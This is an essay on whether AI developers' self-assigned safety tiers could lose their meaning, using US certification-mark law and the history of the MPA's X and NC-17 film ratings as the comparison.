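# Self-applied safety labels for AI systems: what the X and NC-17 film ratings show about protecting a label's meaning

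## Self-declared labels, certification marks and four ways a label loses its meaning

A self-declared label is a rating, tier or seal that a maker gives its own product, with no outside body deciding. AI developers now label the safety of their own models in this way. If anyone may claim a safety tier, will that tier lose its meaning as the X film rating did, and would owning the name prevent that?

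In 1968 the Motion Picture Association (MPA, called the MPAA until 2019), the Hollywood studios' trade body, introduced film ratings. It registered all of them as certification marks except X, which producers could put on their own films. Pornographers began using the X, and the Los Angeles Times reported in *X Film Rating Dropped and Replaced by NC-17* (1990) that many newspapers refused advertisements for X-rated films. The MPA replaced X with NC-17, which it registered, but the new rating soon carried much the same stigma.

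An AI developer assigns its model a safety tier, which is a level on a scale of danger or required safeguards, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) or OpenAI's "High capability". The developer writes the scale and decides where its model falls on it.

### What a label does for a buyer who cannot inspect the product

A shopper who keeps kosher cannot see whether a factory kept meat and dairy apart, so they have to trust a symbol on the packet. *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (Fromer, 2017) explains the value of such symbols through search costs, meaning what buyers spend to find out things about a product that they care about but cannot easily check. A business that buys access to an AI model is in much the same position. It can try the model out, but it cannot see how well the developer guards the model against theft or what tests the developer's staff ran before release.

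The shorthand works only while the products that carry it meet the standard. Fromer imagines a mark for goods lighter than five pounds that the certifier also gives to heavier ones. Buyers who care about weight get the wrong goods, and makers who paid to keep their products light lose sales to makers who did not. If buyers then stop trusting the mark, the honest makers are hurt further. Buyers can also be misled without any cheating if they take the mark to mean "under five pounds" when the certifier meant only "lighter than similar products".

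Much therefore depends on who decides whether a product qualifies for the label. Under self-declaration, the maker decides, and it has the most to gain from a favorable answer. A trade body such as the MPA is somewhat more independent, though the makers still fund it and sit on it. An independent auditor has no stake in the product but usually depends on fees, and Fromer argues that fees alone can lead a certifier to favor its bigger clients, even when the certifier is a nonprofit. The Orthodox Union, the largest American kosher certifier, gets 90 percent of its funding from certification fees.

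In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, adopted a definition of AI certification under which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set in advance. A system therefore has to be independently evaluated before it can be certified. NTIA thought a voluntary certification scheme could help people navigate the AI market if it were rigorous and independent enough. American trademark law uses "certification" more loosely, with weaker requirements for the certifier's independence and no requirement that the certifier do the testing.

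### The American certification mark

The Lanham Act of 1946, the U.S. federal trademark statute, defines a certification mark as a word, name, symbol or device that a person other than its owner uses, or that the owner intends in good faith to let others use, to certify the origin, material, quality, accuracy or other characteristics of that person's goods or services (15 U.S.C. § 1127). A certification mark shows buyers that a product has met a standard, whereas an ordinary trademark distinguishes one seller's goods from another's (Heavner and Segers, 2025).

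The definition is already a problem for a developer that grades itself. When Anthropic describes its own model as ASL-3, it is using a name it created on its own product. Any right it might have in "ASL-3" from that use would be an ordinary trademark right, which would let buyers connect the name with Anthropic but would not certify anything about safeguards.

Under section 1054 of the U.S. Code, certification marks can be registered with the same effect as trademarks if the applicant exercises "legitimate control" over their use. The applicant does not need a factory or shop, but must file a copy of the standards that determine who may use the mark. Registration is optional, and owners of unregistered marks can also have rights, although *Missing the (Certification) Mark* (Rubin, 2019) describes the common-law protection of certification marks as underdeveloped and uncertain. X was therefore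 arguably weakened less by the lack of registration than by the MPA's lack of control over who used it. Fromer recounts that the MPA meant producers to be able to apply X themselves.

The owner's duties appear as grounds for losing the mark, in the U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration* provision, section 1064. Anyone who believes that a registration damages them may petition to cancel it, as may the Federal Trade Commission. For certification marks there are four special grounds, and a petitioner can raise them at any time:

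- the owner does not control the use of the mark, or cannot legitimately do so;
- the owner produces or markets goods or services that carry the mark;
- the owner permits use of the mark for purposes other than certifying;
- the owner "discriminately refuses" to certify someone who meets the standard.

In *Midwest Plastic Fabricators, Inc. v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (1990), the Federal Circuit considered how much control UL had to exercise over its safety mark, which appears on electrical goods. Midwest, which made plastic fittings for electrical conduit, pointed to marked products that had failed impact tests and to counterfeit UL marks on a competitor's pipe. The tests proved little because they did not account for the plastic's age or exposure to sunlight, and UL had responded to the counterfeiting by having its own staff inspect all of that competitor's conduit. UL also had about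 500 inspectors, who carried out some 438,000 inspections in 38,900 factories in 1987. The court held that control means taking reasonable steps, in all the circumstances, to avoid misleading the public, and does not require perfection.

Midwest's other argument is more relevant to AI. UL's contract treated the mark as the manufacturer's own declaration that its goods complied, and Midwest argued that a mark manufacturers apply themselves does not certify anything. The court disagreed. Who applies a mark is a separate matter from what the mark is for, and UL had stated in its registrations only that "representative samplings" conformed to its standards. Manufacturers can therefore declare their own compliance under a certification mark, so long as the mark's owner carries out inspections and can withdraw the mark.

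An AI developer could not own a certification mark for its safety tiers and also put that mark on models it sells. Congress allows the mark's owner to promote the certification program but not to make or sell what the program certifies, because a certifier that competes with its applicants may not judge them fairly. Developers would have to place the mark with a separate body, as the film studios did with the MPA.

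That body would then have to certify anyone who met its standard. Fromer compares this rule against discriminatory refusal to a compulsory license, and Rubin shows how awkward it can be. Alaska's Division of Agriculture runs the ALASKA GROWN mark for plants raised in the state. When Alaska legalized marijuana, the division declined to certify marijuana grown there for fear of losing federal money. The owner of a safety-tier mark would likewise have to certify a rival lab that met the written standard, even if it did not trust that lab.

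The remedies for breaking these rules are weak. Rubin finds that the cancellation provision sets no penalty other than cancellation and gives a rejected applicant no right to sue the certifier for damages or an injunction. A marijuana grower who wants to use the ALASKA GROWN mark, for example, has little reason to ask the government to cancel it.

An owner can also lose a mark if it becomes the generic name for the goods, because a petitioner can then have it cancelled at any time. Nobody can register a generic term in the first place. The test is what the word primarily signifies to the relevant public. Fromer's example is France trying to certify that only French potatoes are "French fries". Under section 1127, an owner can abandon a mark through conduct, including a failure to act, that makes it a generic name or otherwise causes it to lose its significance as a mark. If engineers came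 to call any model with strong safeguards "ASL-3", whoever made it, a claim to own the term would be in danger.

### Infringement, and naming a mark in order to refer to it

The owner of a certification mark has much the same claim against outsiders as the owner of a trademark. The owner must show that the defendant's use is likely to confuse an appreciable number of ordinarily prudent buyers. Federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont weigh eight factors, including the strength of the mark, the similarity of the two signs, evidence of actual confusion, bad faith, and how sophisticated the buyers are.

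The Second Circuit's *International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium, Inc. v. Security University, LLC* (2016) shows how the test works for a professional credential. The consortium, known as ISC2, certifies computer-security specialists, who may then call themselves CISSPs. Security University sold courses for the CISSP exam, and nobody disputed that it could use the name to explain what the courses were for. But its advertisements called one instructor, Clement Dupuis, a "Master CISSP". Dupuis held the credential, but ISC2 offered no "Master" grade. When ISC2 complained, the school's founder replied that Dupuis was a male teacher and therefore fit the dictionary definition of "master".

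The trial judge ruled for the school, reasoning that nobody would think ISC2 was running the classes. The appeals court vacated that ruling. It held that confusion about sponsorship, affiliation or connection counts, not just confusion about who sells the product, and that even a properly certified person can infringe. The judges drew on an earlier trademark-office decision that refused to register "Darjeeling Nouveau" for tea, although the tea was genuine certified Darjeeling. They sent the case back for the trial court to apply the right test, without finding that Security University had infringed. Their reasoning would apply to a developer that had earned a tier under somebody else's mark and then advertised a higher tier that it had made up.

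The school's defense was nominative fair use, the doctrine that people may use a mark to name the thing it belongs to. For example, a newspaper could hardly run a reader poll about the pop group New Kids on the Block without printing the group's name. American courts disagree about how to apply the doctrine. The Ninth Circuit replaces the usual confusion factors with a three-part test: whether the product is hard to identify without the mark, whether the defendant used more of the mark than necessary, and whether the defendant did anything to suggest endorsement. The Third Circuit treats nominative use as a defense that can succeed even where some confusion is likely. The Second Circuit rejected that view and told its trial courts to consider questions similar to the Ninth Circuit's in addition to the eight confusion factors. *Second Circuit Muddies The Trademark Nominative Use Doctrine*,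 on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that people who name a mark for good reasons need quick and cheap certainty, and that the decision gives them less of it.

The doctrine leaves a good deal of room for references to safety tiers. A lab that wrote "we compared our safeguards with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard" would be naming the standard, and even a registered owner probably couldn't stop it. "ASL-3 certified" on the same lab's model card would be much easier to challenge.

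### Why copyright is the wrong body of law

Press accounts often attribute the fate of the X rating to copyright. In 1990 the Los Angeles Times described the X as "non-copyrighted" and reported that NC-17 was copyrighted, and Christianity Today drew the same contrast. Mental Floss's *What Happened to the X-Rating?* attributes the X's fate to trademark in one sentence and to a failure to copyright the system in the next.

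No one could have copyrighted the label X. The federal regulation *Material not subject to copyright* (eCFR) excludes words and short phrases such as names, titles and slogans, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* also excludes single letters and abbreviations. The office excludes systems and methods too, so the author of a book about a new way of processing food can stop people from copying the book but not from using the process. An AI developer has copyright in the text of its safety policy, but it cannot use that copyright to stop a competitor from adopting the same scale of tiers, or the same names for them, in a document the competitor wrote itself.

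### Four ways a label fails

Outside use is the use of a label by people its originator never approved, as when pornographers put X on their films. The Lanham Act addresses this failure most directly, because a mark's owner can sue for infringement to stop it, but only if the owner has kept control of the mark and not let it become generic. The owner cannot stop people from merely referring to the label.

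Redefinition occurs when the body that issues a label changes what it stands for. The statute offers some protection on paper. Each registration contains a certification statement, which describes what the mark certifies, and Rubin notes that the owner may not materially alter it. Fromer nonetheless concludes that certifiers can redefine their marks without oversight, and the case of Swiss watches supports this conclusion. Under its registered statement, SWISS MADE certifies only that a watch's geographical origin is in Switzerland. With that wording in place, the minimum share of a watch movement's value that had to come from Swiss components rose from 50 to 60 percent. When a watchmaker sought to cancel the mark, partly on the ground that its requirements were the wrong ones, the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board replied that whether it liked the standards was not its concern. The bar on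 alteration applies to the registered statement, so an owner that drafts the statement broadly can change nearly all of the requirements under it.

Unchecked award occurs when a label's rightful owner grants it without verifying that the product meets the standard. Fromer's example is a MADE IN USA seal whose certifier did not check where the goods came from. Read literally, the control requirement covers this, but under the UL case it demands only reasonable control, and it is enforced only if someone petitions for cancellation. Cancellation is also an odd remedy for anyone who wants the label to mean something, because it removes the registration that helps stop outsiders from using it.

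Stigma is the refusal of audiences, shops or media to deal with anything that carries a label, whatever the label officially means. The certification-mark provisions contain nothing on it. The closest trademark claim is dilution by tarnishment, where someone else's similar mark harms the reputation of a famous one. ISC2 brought a dilution claim, but the district judge rejected it on summary judgment, without a trial, because ISC2 had not raised a genuine dispute over whether CISSP was famous enough. ISC2 did not appeal that part of the ruling. Even a famous mark would not help against a newspaper that turns away advertisements, because the newspaper is not using the mark and nobody is confused. The newspapers that refused to advertise X-rated films would therefore not have infringed the mark even if the MPA had registered X in 1968.

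## The X rating, 1968 to 1990

### From one seal to four ratings

Before 1968, Hollywood held every film to a single standard, the Production Code, which the MPA enforced from 1934. Only films that followed the Code's long list of moral rules received the association's seal of approval. According to Piepenburg's *Not Yet Rated* (2018), the seal had power because the five largest film companies owned 70 percent of the first-run theaters in the major cities, and those theaters agreed to show only films with the seal. The association could also fine a member $25,000 for breaking the Code, until its lawyers advised it to drop the fines because of antitrust concerns.

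The arrangement broke down after 1948, when the Supreme Court ruled in an antitrust case that the studios had to give up their theaters. Four years later the Court extended First Amendment protection to films. By 1966, according to Milliken's *Rate It X?*, a history of sex in the films of the period, only 59 percent of films shown in the United States had the seal, down from 95 percent before the 1948 ruling. Even the studios had begun to bypass the Code. The Code office refused the seal to Michelangelo Antonioni's *Blow-Up* because of its nudity and sex, and Jack Valenti, who had become the MPA's president in May 1966, backed the refusal. MGM released the film anyway, through a subsidiary that did not belong to the MPA. In *How It All Began*, Valenti recalls that the Code smelled of censorship to him from his first day and that he meant to scrap it as soon as he could.

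Meanwhile, theater owners had lost the protection of the studios, which no longer had a financial stake in defending them. Local police and censors acted against whoever was showing a film. Milliken reports that by 1965 about 60 percent of films in general release faced some kind of local censorship, nearly all of it directed at theaters. In 1959, police in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, arrested theater manager Nico Jacobellis for showing the French film *The Lovers*, and the Supreme Court did not clear him until 1964.

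In April 1968 the Supreme Court held that states and cities could keep children from seeing books and films that they could not deny to adults. That spring it also struck down a Dallas ordinance under which a city board classified films as suitable or unsuitable for people under 16, but only because the criteria were too vague. Piepenburg reports that Valenti thought as many as forty local boards were ready to start classifying films themselves. According to The Christian Century, he was already trying to persuade studio heads and theater owners to limit their own audiences, and the Dallas decision strengthened his case.

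After five months of meetings, Valenti announced the ratings on October 7, 1968. Four days later, The Harvard Crimson reported in *More Mores* (1968) that from November 1, seven people, one of them a child psychologist, would rate every film released in the country. G meant general and M mature audiences. R barred people under 16 unless a parent or guardian came with them, and X barred them altogether.

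The panel rated only the films that producers sent it. According to CARA's *The Movie Rating System* (2010), a history by the MPA's own rating board, the MPA's studios agreed to submit every film they made for theaters, and the theater owners' association agreed to enforce the age limits. Independent producers could choose whether to submit their films. Billheimer points out in *The Rise of the Rating System* that the censors who had enforced the Code ran the new board, and film-makers kept negotiating cuts with them.

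The seal also survived, but only films rated G, M or R received it. Moviegoers therefore could not use it to tell whether the board or the producer had given a film its X.

### Why the MPA left X unregistered

The legal protection for the film ratings other than X may have been thinner in 1968 than is usually thought. Most accounts say that the Motion Picture Association (MPA) registered G, M and R as trademarks that year and left out only X. The MPA's *Notice of Opposition* (2023), filed against a clothing brand called RATED LUX, lists the registrations the association relies on. The earliest are for RATED G, RATED PG, RATED PG-13 and RATED R. The MPA applied for all four on May 27, 1986, and dated its first use of RATED G and RATED R to March 1970. The certificate for RATED G mentions two older registrations but doesn't date them.

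According to Milliken, Valenti lacked interest in X because he apparently felt that neither Hollywood nor the MPA had any use for a rating that marked material that could not have received the seal anyway. An association has little reason to guard a label for films it does not approve.

The theater owners, however, did want an X. Milliken writes that their association insisted on it to protect its members from local prosecution. This explains why the X existed, and it is connected to why the MPA never registered it. Many of the films most likely to bring the police to a theater came from producers who had no intention of dealing with the MPA, and a label that only the MPA could assign would not have covered those films.

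Plagiarism Today, in *How Trademark Law Helped Create “XXX”*, agrees with Fromer that the MPA deliberately left the X open for producers to apply themselves. Fear of an antitrust suit may well have been a motive. The studios had already lost their theaters in an antitrust case, and their lawyers had talked them out of fining members. If theaters turned away unrated films and only the studios' own association could issue ratings, a producer who refused to submit a film would have had almost nowhere to show it, and good grounds to sue. With the X open, that producer could rate the film X and still show it in theaters that required a rating.

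That is an inference from the studios' history, though, and the MPA has not stated it in court. In *Miramax Films Corp. v. Motion Picture Assn. of America, Inc.* (1990), a New York Supreme Court suit over an X-rated film, the judge remarked that nobody had explained the missing registration in the papers or at oral argument.

The evidence suggests that the MPA deliberately left the X unprotected, although Hall, in the encyclopedia entry *X (Rated)*, writes that it "failed to trademark" the rating, and others describe this as a blunder. The MPA treated the X differently from the start by withholding its seal, so leaving the rating unprotected was consistent with the rest of the design. An X that anyone could apply would also have fallen short of the control that certification marks require. And the MPA had plenty of time to correct an oversight. When it filed its four applications in 1986,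 pornographers had been using the X for well over a decade, and it still did not register the letter, though by then it may have been too late to claim it. The MPA probably did not foresee how much the open X would harm film-makers who had nothing to do with pornography.

### Producers who chose their own X

The best-known self-applied X is that of *Midnight Cowboy* (1969), a studio film. Milliken, drawing on the film historian Tino Balio, recounts that the board rated it R. Arthur Krim, the president of United Artists, worried about how the film's treatment of homosexuality would affect young people. He consulted a Columbia University psychiatrist and then gave the film an X instead. The director, John Schlesinger, and the producer, Jerome Hellman, went along with him. The film earned $11 million in the United States, came seventh at that year's box office and won the Academy Award for Best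 Picture. United Artists had rated its own film more severely than the outside board did, on grounds that now look like prejudice, and it does not seem to have lost much as a result.

Other studios did not take this as encouragement. Columbia trimmed *Bob & Carol & Ted & Alice* the same year to avoid an X.

Many independent producers put an X on films they never sent to the board, Milliken writes, often as a publicity stunt. Renold, who sat on the board as a student intern in 1971, adds in *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America* that self-applied ratings accounted for most of the Xs on pure exploitation films. An official X could also sell tickets. When the board gave one to *Sweet Sweetback's Baadasssss Song* (1971), its director, Melvin Van Peebles, printed "Rated X by an all-white jury" on the posters. The film, which he financed himself for $500,000, made $10 million in its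 first run.

*What Change in Film Rating System Means* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) describes how pornographers then multiplied the X into XXX. Hall compares the doubled and tripled letters to the marks that liquor makers once used for strength. The MPA had never issued or defined an XX or an XXX, so a producer who found X too mild could add another. The letters were still informative to customers of these films. In *Alphabet soup* (1990), the critic Roger Ebert wrote that X and XXX conveyed a clear message in pornography. The MPA had intended a different message in 1968, when it used X to tell parents and ticket sellers that a film was for adults.

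### Newspapers refused the X before hard-core films arrived

Some newspapers were refusing advertisements for X-rated films before the early 1970s. But the Los Angeles Times, like most accounts, treats the refusals as a response to the pornographers' takeover of the X, which it dates to those years.

The first appeal of an X rating was for *Greetings*, a low-budget antiwar comedy by Brian De Palma that showed pieces of a pornographic reel. Its distributor, Sigma III, appealed less than a month after the ratings began and argued that a studio film with the same scene would have received an R. A committee of executives from the MPA's member companies rejected the appeal. Sigma III later released a cut version with an R.

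Robert Aldrich's *The Killing of Sister George*, adapted from a British play about a destructive relationship between two women, opened in December 1968, about six weeks after the rating system began. The board gave it an X for a seduction scene that shows no more nudity than a bare breast. Aldrich could not cut the scene enough to satisfy the board without damaging the story, and he lost his appeal. He wrote to Valenti that the X made the public think of the film as a dirty picture that nobody ought to see, and that a single category could not describe both a serious drama for adults and pornography.

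Many newspapers refused to advertise X-rated films, so Aldrich complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), with legal help from the American Civil Liberties Union. He alleged that newspaper syndicates, broadcasters and magazines were colluding with the studios to keep independent producers' X-rated films off the market. The theater owners' association supported him because the bans also limited what its members could show, but he lost. The FCC regulates broadcasting and not the press, so it was an odd place to complain about newspapers.

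That dispute was well under way when *Midnight Cowboy* opened in the spring of 1969. Milliken dates the short boom of hard-core features in theaters, led by *Deep Throat*, to 1972 and 1973, so hard-core pornography cannot have started the newspaper bans, though it may have helped spread them. Soft-core producers are a more plausible cause, since they had been free to use the X from the start. However, Milliken does not record the newspapers' reasons, and *Sister George* drew hostile reviews for its own scene, so some newspapers may have refused its advertisements simply because they disliked the film.

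It is hard to say how many newspapers banned advertisements for X-rated films. The accounts give no list, only words like "so many" for 1969, "several" for the mid-1970s and "many" for the years up to 1990. Not every paper that worried about X-rated films banned their advertisements. Renold describes how the Los Angeles Times grouped all its advertisements for X-rated films together, so that critically praised films appeared beside lurid exploitation films. By 1990, according to a spokeswoman, the paper rejected advertisements for hard-core pornography but had sometimes accepted advertisements for X-rated films that it thought had artistic merit.

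The MPAA had no power over any of this. In 1968 it mailed newspapers a plastic printing insert with a short guide to the ratings and asked them to run it. Many, but not all, did, as the MPAA recalled on the system's fiftieth anniversary.

Renold mentions certain drive-in chains and some theaters, mainly in the Midwest and South, that also refused to play X-rated films, and she estimates that an X could cut a film's revenue by as much as half compared with an R. Billheimer cites a similar estimate, a 50 percent fall in attendance for an X against 20 percent for an R. Neither figure separates the stigma from the effect of the age limit. Even in a town where nobody objected to the rating, an X-rated film lost every customer under the age limit, and young people were the audience Hollywood most wanted at the time.

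The studios were already avoiding the X before *Deep Throat*. In Renold's three months on the board, August to October 1971, it gave an X to six films from major studios. Only *The Decameron* kept the rating, and United Artists had invested little in it because it had only picked the film up for distribution. *The Last Picture Show* got an R without cuts after private negotiations. The companies behind *Dirty Harry*, *Straw Dogs*, *Macbeth* and *The Last Movie* cut their films to get an R.

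### Outside use and the other causes

Outside use of the X made its stigma worse, even if it did not begin it. Studio executives and film-makers told Renold that the public had trouble telling a film like *A Clockwork Orange* from exploitation films that their producers had rated X themselves. United Artists bought separate full-page advertisements for *Last Tango in Paris*, partly to keep it apart from those films. If the MPA had registered the X as a trademark and policed its use, the self-rated films would not have appeared alongside MPA-rated X films in newspaper advertising.

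It would not have removed everything that embarrassed serious film-makers, because the official X applied to a wide range of films. By November 1971 the board was enforcing a rule that any portrayal of sexual intercourse meant an X. Under that rule it gave an X to *Journey Through Rosebud*, a tame film for young people about the hardships of Native Americans, because of a love scene of about ten seconds, shot through a gauzy filter. When the company cut the scene, the rating dropped by two categories.

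The X rating also went to films very different from *Midnight Cowboy*, such as *Beyond the Valley of the Dolls* (1970). Twentieth Century-Fox had hired its director, Russ Meyer, who had made his name with cheap sex comedies, because his films made money. It released the film a week after *Myra Breckinridge*, which was also X-rated. Critics disliked both, an independent producer accused Fox in the trade press of pandering to perverted fantasies, and Milliken describes the pair as caught up in a backlash against pornography. Both were studio films rated under the MPA's own system. Even if the MPA had owned the letter X, Meyer's film and *Midnight Cowboy* would both have been entitled to it.

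Aldrich proposed dividing the category. Many theater owners favored an AO ("adults only") rating that would have separated adult drama from sex films. Valenti refused. According to the film historian Jon Lewis, whom Milliken cites, he did so because the MPA could not control the X and because he did not want its members to make X-rated films.

According to Milliken, Sandler argues in *The Naked Truth* (2007) that by 1973 the MPA and the theater owners had settled on what Valenti called "responsible entertainment", and that the rating board controlled which films got into respectable theaters, much as the old Code office had. R became the mark of a Hollywood film, while X went to foreign films, American independents and pornography. On this reading, the studios could accept a disreputable X because it mostly went to their competitors' films.

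The theory explains Valenti's long refusal to change anything better than carelessness does. It is less convincing about what the studios planned in 1968, since United Artists, Fox and others released X-rated films for several years afterward. No one has shown that the studios used the board against outsiders. The judge in the Miramax case wrote that the company had offered no facts to support its claim that the major studios controlled the raters.

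In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in *Miller v. California* that local community standards would help decide what was obscene, so a film could be legal in one county and lead to prosecution in the next. Milliken argues that after *Miller* almost no member of the theater owners' association could risk ignoring the ratings, and that the obscenity rulings gradually pushed hard-core films out of theaters and onto home video. A theater owner who feared a local prosecutor would have hesitated to show an adults-only film, whatever letter it carried.

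The British Board of Film Censors introduced its own X certificate in 1951 for films unsuitable for under-16s. Hall writes that the public soon associated it with sex, although the category it replaced had been mainly for violent horror films. The public's idea of an adults-only label narrowed to sex even though the censors awarded this X and producers could not apply it to their own films.

Outside use of the X therefore seems to have worsened the rating's problems rather than started them. The rating was already costly, and outside use made it unusable for the mainstream film industry. Without outside use, the X would probably have remained awkward and costly, but a few prestigious films a year would have helped its reputation.

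### The crisis of 1990

By the late 1980s, producers whose films received an X had poor options. Most cut the film until it got an R. They could instead release it unrated, as George Romero did with *Dawn of the Dead*, but Piepenburg cites a 1981 report that members of the theater owners' association, who ran about 85 percent of American theaters, would not show unrated films. The Los Angeles Times estimated in 1990 that for 15 years few distributors had tried to challenge the public's idea of what an X meant by releasing a film with that rating. That year a dozen films faced an X, according to Christianity Today's *MPAA Alphabet Soup*.

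Miramax Films, a New York distributor, went to court over the X rating given to Pedro Almodóvar's *Tie Me Up! Tie Me Down!*. All seven members of the rating board had voted for an X because of two sexually explicit scenes. The appeals board split evenly, which left the X in place because a reversal needed two thirds of the votes. Miramax and Almodóvar refused to cut the film and released it unrated. They asked the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, to change the X to an R or to find the whole rating system arbitrary.

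Judge Charles Ramos dismissed the case in July. He could intervene only if the MPA had acted without a rational basis, and Miramax admitted that the film contained material unsuitable for people under 18. He declined to compare its scenes with clips from R-rated films. He also suspected that Miramax had sued partly for publicity, since it had been using the X in its advertising.

Ramos still harshly criticized the ratings, and the Los Angeles Times' *A Rational Look at an Irrational System* (1990) found his criticism all the harsher because the MPA had won. He called the system censorship by the industry. The board rated films by what an average American parent would want, and he thought the MPA applied this test leniently to violence and severely to sex, without professional advice about what harms children. He urged the MPA to put the ratings on a professional footing or give them up.

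The judge accepted most of Miramax's argument about the X rating. He attributed its stigma to the MPA's failure to register it as a trademark, and found that the stigma cut serious films off from advertising, distribution and income. These findings did not help Miramax, because it had not alleged that the MPA left the rating unregistered in bad faith or knew what would follow. A film-maker could therefore prove that a rating had become stigmatized and still have no claim against the organization that allowed it.

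Maljack Productions also sued the MPA, over *Henry: Portrait of a Serial Killer*. The film had received its X for violence, not sex, so the letter's association with pornography misled audiences about its content. In 1995, after the X rating had ended, a federal appeals court in Washington revived Maljack's claim that the MPA had broken a duty of good faith, without deciding whether the film had deserved an X.

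In July 1990 about 30 directors, including Francis Ford Coppola, Spike Lee and Barry Levinson, petitioned the MPA to add a new rating, either A for "adult" or M for "mature". Mark Lipsky, a New York distributor, had started the petition after the ratings board gave his film *Life Is Cheap... But Toilet Paper Is Expensive* an X. Ebert had been campaigning for an A rating for three years by then, and theater owners had favored a similar rating, AO, during Aldrich's dispute in 1969.

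In August, the Los Angeles Times' *Henry Miller Meets the MPAA* (1990) reported that the board had apparently given an X to Philip Kaufman's *Henry & June*, about the writers Henry Miller and Anaïs Nin in 1930s Paris, and that its American release was uncertain. Universal, a major studio and MPA member, was preparing to appeal when the MPA abolished the X on September 26.

Valenti said he was going back to the original intent of the ratings. He renamed the X rating NC-17 but left the category unchanged, including its bar on children under 17. Lipsky called this an improvement but said it did not solve the problem, because the petitioners had hoped for a rating between R and X.

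## The NC-17 rating since 1990

In 1990 the MPA replaced X with NC-17. It kept the same category but trademarked the new name, and film-makers still dealt with the same theaters and newspapers. The years since are therefore the closest thing to an experiment on whether a trademark would have protected the X rating's meaning. The comparison is rough, because pornography had mostly left theaters by then and people in the film business knew that NC-17 was the X renamed.

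The Motion Picture Association may also have been late to register the rating. In its filing against RATED LUX, it cites only one registration for NC-17, for the words RATED NC-17, which it applied for in April 2000 and obtained in September 2002. It may have registered the symbol alone before then, and an owner can have rights in a mark it has not registered.

NC-17 originally meant "no children under 17". In 1996 the MPA made a small change to this definition on its own authority, rewording it to "no one 17 and under", which raised the minimum age to 18.

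### Promises and first reactions

Valenti called the new rating "unstigmatized". The Los Angeles Times reported that he did not expect trouble over advertising, because newspapers had adopted their bans on X-rated advertising in reaction to pornographic films, and pornographers would not want an official NC-17 on their films. A news analysis in the same newspaper added that pornographers had no reason to pay the MPA for a rating when an X was all their customers needed to see, and predicted that major newspapers would certainly not apply their X bans to NC-17.

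The Los Angeles Times and the New York Times had both published editorials calling for changes to the ratings, but on the day of the announcement officials at both papers said they were not ready to accept every advertisement for an NC-17 film. The Los Angeles Times would continue to have its critics review the subject matter of any film rated above an R, as it had done with X-rated films.

Even so, the first results were good. *Henry & June* opened in October 1990, and many outlets that had refused advertisements for X-rated films, including both of those newspapers, ran its advertisements. Cineplex Odeon, one of the largest theater chains, said it would welcome NC-17 films that met its other standards. But Bob Shaye, the president of New Line Cinema, wondered whether the MPA had just renamed the X and left film-makers with the same problems.

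The MPA let distributors exchange any official X for an NC-17 without a new judgment by the board. *Beyond the Valley of the Dolls* became an NC-17 film in 1990, and a sequel to the soft-core hit *Emmanuelle* followed in 1991. The new labels were accurate, since the MPA had rated both films itself, but a rating meant to escape the X's reputation now covered some of the films that had contributed to it.

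### Refusals by theaters, shops and newspapers

In January 1991 Blockbuster, then the dominant video rental chain, announced that it would not carry NC-17 films. According to *After 25 Years, It's Time to Give Up on the NC-17 Rating* (D'Addario, 2015), the company considered the rating effectively the same as the X, and it had never carried X-rated films. Some theater chains adopted similar policies. When the French director Louis Malle re-edited a love scene in *Damage* (1992) to get an R, TIME explained that he had no choice because many theaters would not show NC-17 films.

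The refusals were still in place twenty years later. The Los Angeles Times' *High hopes, low notes for film world's NC-17 rating* (2012) reported that Cinemark, the country's third-largest theater chain, was among those that would not play NC-17 films. Some newspapers and television stations, mainly in conservative states, refused to run advertisements for them, and Walmart and other retailers would not sell the DVDs. Tom Bernard, who released Pedro Almodóvar's *Bad Education* with an NC-17 in 2004, said the opposition surprised him and that the rating had certainly hurt the film's income.

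The same article reported that more than a dozen films came out with the rating in 1990 and only three in 2011. The real fall was probably less steep, because the rating existed for only the last three months of 1990 and the MPA was converting old X ratings at the time. The only clear early box office success is *Henry & June*, which took $11.5 million, or about $21 million in 2012 money. The Los Angeles Times also counts *The Cook, the Thief, His Wife & Her Lover*, at $14 million in 2012 money, but the board had given that film an X earlier in 1990, so part of its income probably came in before NC-17 existed.

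Later films did not make the rating seem normal. *Showgirls* (1995), Paul Verhoeven's film about Las Vegas dancers, is the only NC-17 film to get a wide release in mainstream theaters, and the Los Angeles Times judged it silly enough to confirm that nobody should take the rating seriously. *Shame*, a drama about sex addiction, was the highest-grossing of the three NC-17 films of 2011 but made less than $4 million. *Blue Is the Warmest Color*, which had won the top prize at Cannes, made over $2.2 million on 142 screens in 2013.

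As with the X, box-office figures cannot be used to separate the effect of stigma from that of the age limit. Sometimes studios worried mainly about the age limit. D'Addario writes that Tri-Star insisted on cutting *Basic Instinct* (1992) to an R because it feared losing teenagers. *Eyes Wide Shut* (1999) is better evidence of stigma, because Stanley Kubrick's nearly three-hour film about an unhappy marriage probably had little appeal to teenagers. Warner Bros. still had its most explicit moments edited to secure an R. D'Addario writes that the studio did this because it would otherwise have lost theaters and space on Blockbuster's shelves.

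A video shop can check a customer's age without banning a film, but Blockbuster would not stock films rated NC-17. The producers of *Bad Lieutenant* (1992) showed it in theaters with that rating and paid for a separate R-rated version solely to get it into Blockbuster.

Refusals to show NC-17 films could also be overcome. D'Addario credits *Shame*'s strong opening to its distributor, Fox Searchlight, which promoted the film aggressively instead of apologizing for it. Cinemark broke its own policy to show *Blue Is the Warmest Color*. The IFC Center in New York went further by enforcing the ban on children only selectively. This helped the film, but the rating no longer described who could get in there.

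### Ways around the rating

The rating system is voluntary, so most distributors that receive an NC-17 don't have to use it. Film scholar Kevin Sandler wrote in The Conversation in 2022 that practically all of these distributors either re-edited the film to an R, released R-rated and unrated versions on home video, or gave up the rating and opened in theaters without one.

A film can avoid an NC-17 by cutting a few seconds. The horror film *Obsession* faced the rating after its premiere at the 2025 Toronto festival because of a scene in which someone smashes a character's head in. According to SlashFilm's *How Obsession's Director Feels About Cut Scenes To Avoid NC-17 Rating*, the director, Curry Barker, removed a few of the blows. He was furious at the time, but by the film's release in 2026 he thought the shorter scene was just as gruesome and better paced. Todd Solondz's contract for *Storytelling*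 (2001) let him keep a graphic sex scene if he covered the bodies with a large red box, and the board gave that version an R.

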